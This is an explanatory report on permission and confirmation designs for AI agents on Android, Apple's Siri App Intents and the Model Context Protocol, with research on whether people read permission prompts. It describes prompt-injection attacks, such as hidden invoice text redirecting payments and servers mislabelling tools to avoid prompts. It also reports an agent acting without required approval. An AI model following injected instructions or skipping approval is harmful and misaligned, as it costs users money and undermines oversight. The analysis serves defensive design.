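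| Pay | The same rule, applied to the banking app. Google doesn't say whether the payment itself triggers a prompt | Gemini should alert the user before a purchase. Google doesn't say whether a bank transfer counts |

By calling the apps' functions, the agent could finish the whole errand without any Android prompt if all three apps kept the default "always allow" setting and the bank accepted the payment without its own check. If the apps had adopted user control, the person might approve all three apps at the start, before the agent had found the payee or the amount.

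Reading the email may be less intrusive than on Windows. Google's sample search function returns summaries of the messages that match a query, so a mail app could give the agent a few results without giving it access to the rest of the mailbox. But the agent writes the query, and nothing in the sample prevents a broad one.

Suppose the invoice contains hidden text with a criminal's account number. A call to pay that account would pass every check in Google's design for AppFunctions, because the agent is on the allowlist, the user has given it access to the bank, and the payment function is switched on. If the agent used the app's screen instead, a user who was watching could notice the wrong account in the live view or on the bank's review page.

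### Choosing the callers in advance

Because of the allowlist, users don't have to decide whether an unfamiliar app should control other apps. Most users have no way to examine how such an app handles their data or how easily an outsider can deceive it. Under Android's older permission model, any app could request access to the camera or contacts, and the user might approve without thinking. An agent that is not on the allowlist can't gain access to other apps' functions by persuading the user, however often it asks. Fewer requests should also reduce permission fatigue.

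An updatable list also lets its maintainer remove an approved agent that turns out to be dangerous. Phones that receive the update will then block the agent's calls, which would be much faster than waiting for every user to find the right page in Settings.

The drawback is that users can reject an approved agent but can't approve one that the platform has left out. Google develops both Android and Gemini, so it has a commercial interest in which rival agents get the same access. Android Authority expects the Agents page to include agents from other companies, which would ease this concern, but users can't tell from a list of approved agents why others are missing. Published criteria and a way to appeal would make the arrangement easier to defend, particularly now that apps can't see which agent is calling them.

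The allowlist also controls only which agents may call an app's functions, and an approved agent can still pay the wrong person. Google could keep the allowlist and add a confirmation for the few functions that spend money, send messages or delete things. That would bring back some prompts, but far fewer than per-action approval would, and each could show the exact values in the call.

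## Apple: confirmation and authentication for App Intents

Before Siri carries out an action in an app, Apple's systems assess its risk and ask the user to confirm it if the risk seems high. App developers can also add their own confirmations and require the user to unlock the device first. Apple has explained the general idea behind its risk assessment but not the detailed rules, so neither users nor developers can fully predict when Siri will ask for confirmation. Google has not described a similar risk-based confirmation step for Android's AppFunctions.

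### How Siri runs an App Intent

An App Intent is an action that an app declares to Apple's systems so that Siri and other system features can run it. The developer writes the code for the action, lists the values it needs and describes the app's content, such as photos or calendar events, as "entities" that Siri can refer to. Many intents adopt a schema, Apple's template for a common type of action. For example, once a photo app's delete command adopts the "deleteAssets" schema, Siri's language model can call it as a tool.

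When a person asks Siri for something, the model chooses the intent and fills in the values. It can draw on what is on the screen, content the app has indexed and what the person has done before. If someone often messages a friend in one app, Siri may use that app without being told to. NowSecure, a security company, warns its customers in *What AppSec Teams Need to Know About App Intents* (2026) that the app doesn't have to be open.

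Under this arrangement, apps don't call each other directly. If a user wants to send a photo from one app to a friend through another, Siri gets the photo from the first app and passes it to the second. The system starts both intents, so it can check each one, even if neither developer considered the other's app. If the first app could call the second directly, the second would have to decide for itself whether to trust the request.

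At first, this worked best for actions that matched one of Apple's schemas. In the forum thread *Adopting AppIntents and AppEntities for Apple Intelligence*, an Apple engineer told a developer that other apps could make as many as ten intents available to Siri automatically. But developers couldn't tell from Apple's documentation how far the new Siri would support custom intents, and one called the documentation "ambiguous and at times contradictory" in *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*.

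Apple removed most of this restriction on 3 November 2026 with a developer preview in the iOS 27.3 beta. Siri can carry out "any custom action" a developer has built, such as booking a table or placing an order, according to the announcement quoted in *Siri AI Open to “All” Developers* (Michael Tsai, 2026).

The same preview adds "skills", text files in which a developer explains how to combine several actions. According to the journalist Federico Viticci, whom Tsai also quotes, Siri first loads only the names and descriptions of the available skills, then the full instructions for the one it needs. Apple's engineers have described the risk assessment as a check on each intent, so a skill with four steps could presumably require up to four confirmations.

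### The attack Apple's engineers had in mind

Apple's *Secure your app* (2026), a developer session at the company's June conference, is mostly about prompt injection. Its example is an imaginary social network for tea drinkers called Loose Leaf, which has an agent that can organise a tea party by checking the user's calendar, choosing guests and ordering tea. Anyone can send the user a calendar invitation, so an attacker could send one containing instructions for the agent to delete the user's data.

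Willy distinguishes two effects of such an attack. In "data poisoning", the agent performs the right kind of action with the wrong values, such as sending a message to the attacker when the user wanted to write to their mother. In "action poisoning", it performs a different action. For example, a user asks for a summary of an email, and the agent opens a malicious web page and sends the email's contents to it.

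He advises developers to list every source of text that an outsider could have written and work out what harm each action could do. In Loose Leaf, ordering tea could cost the user money, a public post could leak private information, and deleting a photo could be permanent if the app has no undo feature. He recommends asking for confirmation before actions with serious side effects, and blocking significantly risky ones while the device is locked.

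Willy accepts that prompt injection is an unsolved research problem. Developers can mark untrusted text to warn the model about it, but an attacker may find wording that defeats the markers. He therefore recommends starting with deterministic measures, which work the same way every time and are easier to audit. Apple's confirmations are meant to be one such measure, because the check happens after the model chooses an action and before the app carries it out.

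### When the system asks for confirmation

According to Akshay, after Siri's model chooses an intent, a separate component called Risk Evaluation assesses the risk from the intent's "risk metadata", which describes its side effects, and from the current state of the system. If it rates the overall risk as high, Siri prompts the user to confirm. If the user declines, the intent doesn't run.

The metadata comes from the schema, so the system automatically treats an intent that adopts "deleteAssets" as destructive. Akshay also counts sending data off the device and changing shared content as potentially risky. He describes the metadata as internal, and developers don't set it.

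The state of the system matters because harmless actions can become part of an attack. Akshay gives the example of a kitchen timer, which an attacker can't do much damage by setting, but which can have a label written by the model. Hidden text in an email could make Siri store malicious instructions in the label, and Siri would read them again the next time the user asked for a list of timers. The system therefore sometimes requires confirmation for timers. Akshay doesn't list the factors that determine this, but whether Siri has just read something from an outsider would be an obvious one.

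Whether Siri asks for confirmation can also depend on whether an item is shared. In another session, the Apple engineer Antonio Cancio explains that Siri may change a personal calendar event without asking but may ask before it changes a lunch with other people. Siri can only make this distinction if the app provides the information. Apple's *OwnershipProvidingEntity* documents how an app can mark an item, such as an album, as shared or public so that the system asks before an intent acts on it. If the developer doesn't do this, Siri treats the album as private and may skip the confirmation.

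Siri asks for confirmation after it has gathered all the values, which is the right time because the prompt can then include the event or photo in question, with the title and picture that the app supplies. This is more informative than Android's session consent, which seems to cover a whole app before the agent has started work. But a user who sees only "Summer party" still has to know which summer party this refers to.

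### Confirmations that developers add

Developers can ask the user for confirmation themselves instead of leaving it to the system. Apple's *requestConfirmation()* recommends calling this method, available since iOS 16, before any work that "might be destructive or unsafe". If the user cancels, the method throws an error and the app can stop. Since 2024, developers have also been able to make the request conditional, according to Apple's *App Intents updates*.

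This lets developers guarantee a prompt, but Apple hasn't described a way to prevent one. If the system and the app both show a confirmation prompt, the user could have to confirm the same deletion twice.

Apple's advice for irreversible actions amounts to confirming them and requiring authentication. Developers can also let users undo some actions by having the intent adopt "UndoableIntent", which Apple added to its list of changes in June 2026. For a deleted photo, undo may well be a better safeguard than a prompt, because it still helps a user who tapped Confirm without reading. It can't help much with a message that somebody has already read.

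### Authentication and the locked phone

People can use Siri without unlocking their phones, which is convenient when their hands are full but also lets a thief use it. An intent's authentication policy determines whether it can run while the phone is locked. Apple's *IntentAuthenticationPolicy* lists three options: the intent can run at any time, require authentication, or require the person to unlock the particular device that will run it.

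Custom intents default to the most permissive of the three options. According to Apple's *authenticationPolicy*, they can run on a locked device unless the developer chooses otherwise. Some developers want this. In the forum thread *App Intents vs. Lock Screen*, one developer was building an app to process orders from the lock screen without any intervention, and an Apple engineer pointed to the policy setting. But developers who never think about lock screens also get this default, and the 27.3 preview will let Siri AI call many more custom intents.

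Schemas are safer in this respect. Each has a default policy based on how sensitive the action and its data are. Developers can make the policy stricter, but if they try to weaken it, their app won't build, and an error message gives the minimum policy Apple allows.

Authentication protects against someone who has the phone but can't unlock it. It does little against prompt injection, because the owner has usually already unlocked the phone when Siri reads a malicious email. Unlocking the phone also doesn't show that the owner agrees to a particular payment, so a risky intent generally needs confirmation as well.

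Apple's engineers give slightly different accounts of the system's role. An answer in the forum thread *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents* suggests that "dynamic risk evaluation" triggers both confirmations and authentication checks. In the conference session, Akshay ties the risk assessment only to confirmations and presents authentication as a fixed policy. His account is more detailed, and the documentation supports it, so developers shouldn't count on the system to add an unlock requirement they left out.

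### What shipped in iOS 27, and where

Siri AI arrived with Apple's autumn 2026 software and was still in beta in October. It needs an iPhone 15 Pro or later. According to the German article *Siri AI fehlt in der EU auch mit iOS 27.2*, iOS 27.2 redesigns a settings page where users choose which apps Siri may use. Each choice covers the whole app and stays in effect until the user changes it. Users can therefore block Siri from a banking app, but they can't use this setting to let Siri check the balance while blocking payments.

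The table shows how far the features had got by early November.

| Feature | Status | Where the new Siri is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Siri AI, with confirmations for risky intents | Public beta | iPhone, iPad and Apple Watch in the EU. In June, Apple also excluded China |
| Custom intents for any app, and skills | Preview for developers | The same restrictions apply to Siri AI itself |

Ordinary users will get the features in the second row in a few months, and Apple plans to accept finished apps in the spring, according to ETV Bharat's *Apple Expands Siri AI App-Integration To All Developers* (2026). Europeans can use Siri AI on a Mac. Early reports, including Engadget's *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely*, said it was also expected on Apple Watches in Europe, but by November Apple had confirmed that it was unavailable there. *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet*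 reports only the later status, not the change of plan.

### Other companies' agents

Apple and the EU disagree about which agents may do what Siri does, and this account of the dispute comes only from Apple. Apple claims that regulators read the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that sets rules for very large platforms, as requiring "nearly unlimited access" to a device for any AI system. Apple proposed introducing an intermediary called Trusted System Agent over 18 months, through which other assistants could use the same features as Siri AI. MacRumors' *New Siri AI Features Won't Be Available in EU Later This Year* (2026) quotes Apple's statement that the European Commission refused.

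The November preview lets more apps work with Siri but doesn't let other assistants replace it. Android at least has an allowlist that an outside agent could join. On an iPhone, Siri chooses among other apps' intents, so Apple has firm control over the prompts and users can't choose a different agent.

When a company builds an agent inside its own app with Apple's Foundation Models framework, any confirmations have to come from the developer. Apple recommends using "onToolCall", which runs the developer's code before every tool call. The model can't bypass this code. In the Loose Leaf example, the code lets most tools run but stops a tea order until the user agrees.

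### What developers asked for

Developers have asked for more control and better records in Apple's forums. Some of what they wanted already existed.

*Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions* asks whether developers can mark an intent as needing approval, declare how risky it is, require stronger authentication and see an audit trail of Siri's actions. An Apple engineer replied that the session was about a different framework and suggested the main forums. The reply did not address whether these features exist, but the documentation helps answer that.

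| Request | What Apple documents |
|---|---|
| A standard way to require approval | Yes, through requestConfirmation() |
| Authentication before a sensitive action | Yes, through the authentication policy |
| A risk level that the developer declares | Not in the June 2026 list of changes. Apple assigns risk through schemas, and developers can declare only whether content is shared or public |
| An audit trail of Siri's actions | Not in the June 2026 list of changes. An app can presumably keep its own record of the intents it runs |

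A longer proposal, *Enhancement*, asked for a policy check before each step of a multi-step task. The check would receive the intent, its values and the identity of the calling agent, then allow the action, refuse it, require confirmation or warn the user. For instance, it would normally allow an agent to read a calendar but would always require confirmation for a bank transfer. The proposal is sensible, though its author has a stake in the idea because he publishes a similar open-source tool for coding agents. Apple had not replied by 18 August.

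Apple already has part of the proposal in place. Risk Evaluation checks each intent before it runs and can require confirmation, and "onToolCall" lets developers write a similar policy for agents inside their own apps. The proposal would add a policy for Siri that developers could see and adjust, and a record of each decision.

Another developer asked in *App Intents* how Siri AI combines several intents and whether apps must pass a special review before Siri can use them. Nobody had answered by 13 June. The skills Apple announced in November are a partial answer to the first question.

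### The invoice errand with Siri

Suppose the person from the earlier examples asks Siri AI to find an invoice in their email, save it and pay it. Siri AI already works with Apple's Mail and Files apps. The example assumes that the bank has built a payment intent and that Apple has publicly released the features in the 27.3 preview.

| Step | Would the system ask? | What the app's developer can add |
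|---|---|---|
| Find and read the invoice | Probably not, since reading has no direct side effect | An unlock requirement |
| Save it to a folder | Probably not if the folder is private. A prompt is more likely if Siri would change shared content or overwrite a file | A confirmation before overwriting |
| Pay it | Possibly, but Apple hasn't explained how it assesses a custom payment intent | A confirmation with the payee and amount, and an unlock requirement |

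The payment is the least certain step. Akshay explained that risk metadata comes from schemas, which custom intents don't have. He also said that all intents have risk metadata, so the system may have another way to assess custom intents, but he didn't describe it. Hindustan Times' *iOS 27.3 gives iPhones agentic AI powers* claims that Siri AI won't make payments autonomously. It gives no source, and Apple's announcement mentions placing orders.

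A careful bank would therefore call requestConfirmation() itself and show the payee and amount. It would also have to change the default authentication policy, or the payment intent could run on a locked phone.

Suppose the invoice contains hidden text with a criminal's account number. Willy calls this data poisoning. The user asked for a payment and expects to confirm one, so they might not notice that the account is wrong. Action poisoning may be easier to catch, because a request to confirm a payment would surprise a user who had only asked Siri to summarise the invoice.

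Apple's design has one clear advantage here over the approvals on Windows and in Android's screen automation. A component separate from the model that reads the invoice decides whether to ask the user, whereas on the other two systems the same model may do both. The hidden text can still change what Siri tries to do, but it can't get Siri to skip the check simply by including an instruction to do so.

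### Fewer prompts, but less predictable ones

With risk-based prompting, users don't have to confirm every timer and playlist, which should reduce permission fatigue and make the remaining prompts stand out. Apple's engineers gave no figures for how often Siri asks for confirmation or how often people refuse, so this benefit is plausible but unproven.

Apple's Passwords app can change a user's weak passwords by visiting websites on their behalf. According to 9to5Mac, the app may first ask for temporary access to verification codes in Messages or Mail, and it then works without further prompts. The access lasts longer when there are more passwords to change. A single approval suits a narrow task like this because the user understands its purpose from the start. With an open-ended request to Siri, the user would know much less about what they were agreeing to.

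A drawback of Apple's approach is that when Siri changes an event without asking, the user can't tell whether the system classified the change as safe or the app's developer forgot to mark the event as shared. Someone who has seen Siri ask before one deletion may also assume that it always will, and pay less attention to the next request.

Developers can test whether a prompt appears in their app, but the result may differ when Siri has just read a stranger's email. The safe response is to add their own confirmation to any dangerous action. If many developers do that, users will see more prompts, sometimes two for the same action, and Apple will lose some of the benefit it was aiming for.

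Apple could publish a minimum set of actions that always require confirmation and keep the other details secret. There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, since an attacker who knew exactly what triggers a prompt could try to stay just below the threshold. Apple already discloses a minimum for authentication when a developer chooses too weak a policy. If it similarly guaranteed that Siri will always ask before sending money or permanently deleting something, users and developers would know what to expect, and the system could still decide case by case about everything else.

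## The Model Context Protocol: scopes at connection and approval of tool calls

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an agreed message format that lets an app connect an AI agent to outside services, such as a mailbox or a bank. It can't make the app ask for approval before the agent uses them, so whether a prompt appears usually depends on who built the app. Microsoft, Google and Apple, by contrast, control the operating systems that agents run on and can make those systems show a prompt before an agent acts. A lot of software now relies on MCP. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits.

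People who use MCP give permission in two ways that are easy to confuse. When they connect a service, they authorise the app to use their account there, and that access can continue long after the task ends. Later, before the agent uses one of the service's tools, the app may prompt them to approve that call. For example, someone who connects a bank has not yet approved any particular payment, and the bank stays connected if they refuse one.

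### From the list of tools to the call

The Model Context Protocol overview calls the app, such as a chat assistant or code editor, the "host". A "client" inside the host handles the connection to a "server", the program that offers a service's tools and data.

Suppose a person gives the invoice errand to a chat app connected to three servers, one each for their email, files and bank. The payment would go like this:

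1. The client sends the bank's server a "tools/list" request. The server replies with its tools, giving each a name, a description and a list of the values it needs. One of them is "create_payment", which needs an account number and an amount.
2. The language model, which has already read the invoice, chooses "create_payment" and fills in the values.
3. The host decides whether to show the person a permission prompt.
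4. If the person allows the call, or the host doesn't ask, the client sends a "tools/call" request with the tool's name and values. The server makes the payment and returns the result.

The person is involved only in step 3, which happens inside the host and involves no MCP message. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and use them by itself. Its diagram shows no step between the model's choice of a tool and the call. The call includes the protocol version and some details of the client, but has no standard field for whether a person approved it. The bank can therefore receive the same message whether or not the host asked the person for approval.

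### Scopes: what the person authorises at connection

The person first had to connect the bank. MCP uses OAuth, a standard that lets a service give an app limited access without sharing the person's password.

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how a client gets access to a server. The client contacts the server without any credentials. The server refuses and should name the scope the client needs, such as "files:read" for reading files. The client then opens a browser page where the person signs in to the service and approves the access. The client receives an access token, a string of characters that it attaches to every later request. It may also receive a refresh token that lets it get new access tokens without asking the person again.

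A token works only at the server it is meant for, so a mail server can't use its token at a bank's server. Clients should request only the scopes they need, but if a server doesn't name any, the client requests every scope in the server's published list. That list is supposed to contain the minimum for basic functions, so the user relies on the server's developer to keep it short.

The client can request more access when the agent needs it, a feature that the Model Context Protocol (2025) list of changes dates to November 2025. Suppose the agent can already read the person's files and now has to save the invoice. The file server refuses the request and returns "files:write" as the missing scope. The client then sends the person back to the sign-in page to approve the new scope along with all the scopes it requested before, because it could otherwise lose permission to read when it gains permission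 to write. As a result, access tends to grow as the agent takes on new tasks, and the procedure has no step for giving a scope back.

Some connections never show a consent page. Authorisation is optional in MCP, and under the specification, servers that run as local programs should take their credentials from the computer's environment. In practice this often means a key pasted into a settings file. Whoever installs such a server decides what it can reach, perhaps without noticing.

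### What remains after the invoice

Each service names its own scopes, so the ones in this table are only examples.

| Step | Scope | What the agent may still be able to do a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Find the invoice | mail:read | Read any message in the mailbox |
| Save it | files:write | Change any file the scope covers |
| Pay it | payments:create | Pay any account the bank allows |

None of these scopes specifies the invoice, the supplier or the amount. Suppose the person asks the same agent a week later to summarise some newsletters, and one contains hidden instructions to pay a stranger. If the agent follows them, the bank's server will check that the token is valid and covers payments, but the token doesn't show that the errand finished a week ago.

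WorkOS, which sells login and authorisation software, gives an example with a shorter delay, in which an agent calls "delete_production_database" using an administrator's scope the user granted three hours earlier. Under MCP, the request proceeds. WorkOS also warns that the name of MCP's procedure for requesting more scopes, "Step-Up Authorization Flow", will mislead people. The procedure checks whether the client has enough access but not whether a person is still there.

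Closing the chat doesn't necessarily end this access. The 2026 version of MCP has no sessions of its own, and each request includes a token. Access lasts until the tokens expire or the person withdraws it, usually by disconnecting the service in the host or changing a setting at the bank.

### Approving a call once or always

An approval in the host can also last longer than the task it was given for. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes hosts that offer a choice between "Allow Once" and "Always Allow" for each tool. In its example, a user answering a customer's enquiry lets an agent search some files for prices, then tires of the prompts and clicks "Always Allow". The agent later uses the same tool to search the user's whole home directory, and the host shows no prompt because the rule covers the tool whatever values the agent gives it.

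Some hosts can limit an "Always Allow" rule to one project folder. The rule then applies only while the agent is working on that project, but the tool can still search outside the folder. Li and colleagues also found that Claude Code and Cursor, two coding agents, apply finer rules to their built-in functions than to the same functions offered through MCP. A host's developers know what their own functions do, but an MCP tool could do almost anything.

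"Always Allow" would be a poor choice for the invoice because it would cover every later payee and amount. With that rule in the host and a valid token for the bank, the agent could make the payment requested in the newsletter without an approval prompt from the host.

### What the 2026 specification requires

The latest revision of the MCP specification is dated 28 July 2026. The specification uses "MUST" for requirements and "SHOULD" for recommendations that developers may depart from for good reason. The words have these meanings only when written in capitals.

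| Subject | What the specification asks for | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | "there SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny tool calls | Recommendation |
| Sensitive operations | Clients ask the user to confirm them | Recommendation |
| Values in a call | Clients show them to the user before sending them to the server | Recommendation |
| Records | Clients log the use of tools | Recommendation |
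| Tokens | Servers accept only tokens meant for them | Requirement, if the server uses MCP's authorisation |
| Annotations, a server's hints about how its tools behave | Clients distrust them unless they trust the server | Requirement |

The overview seems stricter. The November version (Model Context Protocol, 2025) contained the sentence "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", and it was still there two weeks before the July release. Li and colleagues treat this as a requirement. But under the specification's own rule, "must" is binding only in capitals, and here it is in lower case. A host that runs some tools without asking therefore goes against MCP's principles and advice but may still comply with the standard.

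The 2026 revision made it easier for a server to ask a question in the middle of a call, which previously required a connection that stayed open. Now a bank's server can reply to a payment request with a question, and the client resends the request with the answer. In the release announcement, Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase says its tools will be able to ask for confirmation of the cost of a new project or of a query that would delete data. The service's developers, who know what the tool does, can write this prompt. But the answer comes through the host, so the server has to trust that the host asked a person.

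Other changes listed by the Model Context Protocol (2026) tighten authorisation. If a sign-in response identifies the authorisation server that sent it, the client must check that this is the right server before using the response to get a token. Clients also must not reuse their credentials for one authorisation server at another.

Requests over the web now have to include the tool's name in a header, a label that network equipment can read without opening the whole message. An employer that routes its agents' traffic through a gateway could block every call to "create_payment", even if its employees have approved them.

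### Why hosts differ

The overview states that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". A server can reject a badly formed request, but it has no access to the host's screen and can't detect whether anyone clicked Allow. Even a required approval field wouldn't solve this, because a host could fill it in without asking the user.

The host and the server also often come from different organisations. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that a typical deployment is more complex than an arrangement between one user and one app, and that its trust relationships can cross company boundaries. A bank that runs a server may have good reason to want a prompt before every payment, but the maker of the chat app decides whether its users see one.

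An operating system can make part of that decision instead of the host, as Windows does with its connector proxy, but only for calls that go through the proxy.

When Michael and Roesner compared commercial agents in early summer 2026, the hosts already behaved quite differently. The Claude chatbot let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Claude created an email draft without asking, although the permission was set to "Needs approval". The logged MCP call contained the tag "approvalRequired: false", and Claude claimed that it had inferred permission from the user's request. A chatbot's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but the tag confirms that the host treated approval as unnecessary. The user could prevent this only by blocking the tool.

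ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action that had a permission policy and offered no way to approve anything in advance. So someone who used both apps could see a prompt every time in ChatGPT and sometimes none in the other. Both products change often, so these settings may have changed since.

### Tool descriptions and annotations

Servers can add annotations to their tools to help a host identify risky calls and ask for approval only for those. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026) explains that the annotations describe whether a tool only reads, whether it is destructive, whether it is idempotent (repeating the same call has no further effect) and whether it reaches outside its local environment. For the invoice errand, a host could let the agent search the mailbox freely but ask before it overwrites a file. It could also ask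 before the agent repeats a payment call that isn't idempotent, to help prevent a double payment.

According to Stacklok's *Tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems* (2026), the host should assume by default that a tool without annotations may be destructive, that repeating a call may have further effects, and that the tool reaches outside systems. Forgetting to annotate a tool should therefore lead to extra prompts.

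The server's developer writes the annotations, and nobody has to check them. A malicious server can misdescribe its tools, feed the model hidden instructions or misuse the data it receives. If a host skipped the approval prompt for every tool marked read-only, a false label would be enough to avoid the prompt. Clients must therefore treat annotations as untrusted unless they trust the server. A host can still act on a warning from an unknown server, since the worst result is an unnecessary prompt, but it shouldn't drop a prompt because a tool from that server is labelled harmless.

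Accurate annotations also can't describe the danger of combining tools. Hungerford and colleagues argue in the same Model Context Protocol post that users routinely mix tools from several servers, so the risk depends on the whole session. They quote a suggestion to label whether a tool reads private data, sees untrusted content or can send data out. The host would then never allow all three once the agent had read untrusted content.

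The invoice errand would come close to breaking that rule, because the agent reads a private mailbox and an outsider's invoice before it makes a payment. If a payment counts as sending data out, a strict host would have to block the errand the person asked for, so a host that asked for approval before the payment would be more useful. MCP's contributors haven't settled this, and a Model Context Protocol page still lists the relation between annotations, trust and human approval as an open question.

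### Names that hide what a tool does

Even a trustworthy server can confuse the person approving its tool calls. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, points out that people have to judge whether a call will spend, publish or delete something, but technical tool names don't show this. One of the specification's own examples of a valid name is "DATA_EXPORT_v2", which doesn't show what data the tool exports or where the data goes. Developers can add a readable title, but they don't have to.

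Tool names also need to be unique only within one server. If a mail server and a web server each offer "search", the prompt "Allow search?" doesn't show which one the agent is trying to call. The specification advises hosts to tell such tools apart, for example by putting a server identifier before the tool name, but not to rely on the name a server gives itself, because two servers may use the same one.

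Showing the payee and the amount would make a payment prompt clearer, as it would with Android's AppFunctions, but some values are as obscure as the names. For tasks that take several calls, the specification advises servers to store the details and give the model a code that refers to them. In its example, a shop's server creates a basket and returns the code "bsk_a1b2c3", which the model includes in each call to add an item.

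If a bank worked this way, the agent could prepare a payment in one call and send it in another, and the approval prompt for the second call might show only a code. To show the user the payee and amount, the host would have to store them from the first call, or the bank's server would have to issue its own confirmation request that included them.

### Narrower permissions for servers and scopes

Some researchers want to narrow the permissions themselves, so that less depends on the approval prompt. According to Yan, AgentBound applies manifest-style permissions to MCP servers. A manifest declares what a program may access, like the list of permissions in an Android app. For the invoice errand, the file server's manifest might let it write only to a single folder. An attempt to change a file elsewhere would then fail, even if the person had clicked "Always Allow".

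Manifests probably suit servers better than agents, because a server offers a fairly stable set of tools and someone can work out in advance what it needs. But a manifest has to permit everything the server does in normal use, which for the bank's server includes making payments.

MiniScope narrows the scopes instead. According to Yan, it reconstructs the hierarchy of a service's permissions from its OAuth configuration. The hierarchy shows, for example, that full access to a mailbox includes permission to read it. Michael and Roesner report that MiniScope finds the smallest set of necessary privileges by solving an integer linear program, an optimisation problem whose variables are whole numbers.

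In a simple version, each scope would have a variable equal to 1 if the agent receives the scope and 0 otherwise. The solver would look for the combination of scopes that gives the least access but still permits every call the task needs. If the agent only had to find an invoice, the solver would choose "mail:read" over a scope that also allowed sending and deleting messages.

MiniScope enforces its permissions without a language model, so hidden text in an invoice can't change what it allows. Its security still depends on the companies that supply the tools being trustworthy. Users can change permissions only between sessions, so someone who notices a mistake halfway through a long task can't correct the permissions until the session ends.

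An optimiser can also choose only from the scopes that a service offers. If the bank has one scope for all payments, the smallest set that lets the agent pay the invoice also lets it pay a criminal. Li and colleagues' own system, ConLeash, avoids this limit by tying approvals to details of the call, such as the recipient. A bank could also offer a scope for a single payment to a named account, up to a fixed amount. The authorisation page would then tell the user who would be paid, and the agent could not use the scope again after paying the invoice.

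## Whether people read, understand and refuse permission prompts

Windows, Android, Apple's systems and MCP all depend at some point on a person's answer to a permission prompt. Researchers studied these answers long before AI agents existed, mostly on phones and in web browsers. In field data, people refuse some requests most of the time and others rarely, although security specialists have often concluded that users click through everything.

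A person can read a prompt and misunderstand it, or refuse it for a mistaken reason, so attention, understanding and refusal need separate evidence.

### Do people look?

*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) studied the list of permissions that Android used to show before it installed an app. The list appeared on a final page after the user pressed "Download", and the user could either accept everything or cancel. In September 2011 the researchers surveyed 308 Android users, recruited through adverts inside apps, and asked what they had looked at before their latest download. Only 17.5 per cent said they had looked at permissions, while 71 per cent said they had looked at some kind of review.

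People tend to overstate their interest in security, so the team also watched 25 people install apps on their own phones. They advertised the sessions as interviews about choosing and using apps, and didn't reveal until the end that they researched security. They asked each participant to find and install a coupon app. After the participant passed the permissions page, the interviewers asked what had been on it.

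The researchers excluded one person because they had never installed an app without help. Of the other 24, four had looked at the permissions, ten hadn't looked but knew that the page listed them, and ten didn't know the list existed. Two people in the last group had mistaken the page for legal terms.

The percentage comes from four people out of 24, so its 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 5 to 37 per cent. But the survey produced almost the same figure with a different method and different people, which makes the estimate more credible.

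Three of the ten who knew about the list said they had stopped looking at it. One participant used to worry about apps that requested her location, but gradually stopped because so many of them did. This looks like habituation, a weakening response to something that keeps happening without consequence.

Users have to respond to Android's newer run-time prompts before they can carry on, but they can do so without reading them. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes a 2006 laboratory experiment with a browser warning that also required a response. Fifteen of the 22 participants quickly clicked through the warning without reading it, even though they knew they were supposed to look for security indicators. Only one could later tell the researchers what it had said.

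### Do people understand?

In the 2011 survey of Android users, 302 people each answered three quiz questions drawn at random from a set of eleven. Each question showed a permission in Android's own words and offered four possible meanings, one or more of which could be correct. Eight people, or 2.6 per cent, answered all three correctly, and the average score was 21 per cent.

An answer counted as correct only if it included every right meaning and no wrong ones, but 53 per cent contained at least one right meaning. Many people therefore had a rough idea of what a permission was about but were wrong about its limits. For example, Android listed the permission to make phone calls under the large heading "Services that cost you money". About 35 per cent of people recognised that the app could place calls, but 32 per cent thought it could charge purchases to their credit card.

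In the interviews, Felt and colleagues asked participants to explain the permissions of an app they had recently used. On average, participants explained 39 per cent correctly. The interviewers then asked whether the app could send text messages without the participant's knowledge. Nine of the 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. One who got it wrong had some experience as an Android developer. He didn't know that sending texts required its own permission, so he assumed two of the app's other permissions covered it.

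People who connect an AI agent to a service face the same difficulty. A scope called "mail:read" might not allow the agent to send anything, but users can be sure of that only if they know the service has a separate scope for sending.

A permission list doesn't show when an app will use its access. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, tested whether people could work this out from what was on their screens. They gave 36 people modified Android phones to use as their own for a week. The phones recorded every attempt by an app to use a protected resource and took screenshots during some of them. At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants their screenshots and asked them to choose from a list what the app had been doing.

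Participants chose correctly 44 per cent of the time when the app was visible or had given some other sign that it was running, and 29 per cent of the time when it was running unseen in the background. Guessing among the five possible answers would have produced about 20 per cent. The result shows that people learn little from the screen alone about what software is doing, so the wording of a prompt has to supply most of the information. It doesn't show how well participants would have understood a prompt, because they hadn't seen one.

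Many people misunderstood the User Account Control prompt in Windows in a different way. Microsoft wrote in 2009 that the prompt's main purpose was convenience. If people had needed to switch to an administrator's account for tasks requiring administrative rights, most would have switched once and stayed there. But many believed the prompt let them stop malware from gaining those rights. The switch to a separate desktop seemed to reinforce that belief, as did the prompt's appearance, which implied that clicking yes gave the rights only to the operation described.

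Microsoft was describing its impression of users, which is weaker evidence than a measurement. Still, it suggests that someone could understand every word of a prompt but be wrong about how much protection their answer provided, a mistake that a quiz about the wording would miss.

### Do people refuse?

In the 2011 survey, 56.7 per cent of respondents claimed they had at least once decided not to install an app because of its permissions. The interviewers also asked for details of the app and the objection, which only five of the 25 participants could provide.

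Two of those five understood very little. One couldn't correctly describe any of the permissions on an app they used, and the other could describe two out of seven. People can evidently refuse permissions without understanding them. Only two of the 25 participants paid attention to permissions, understood them reasonably well and had cancelled an installation because of them.

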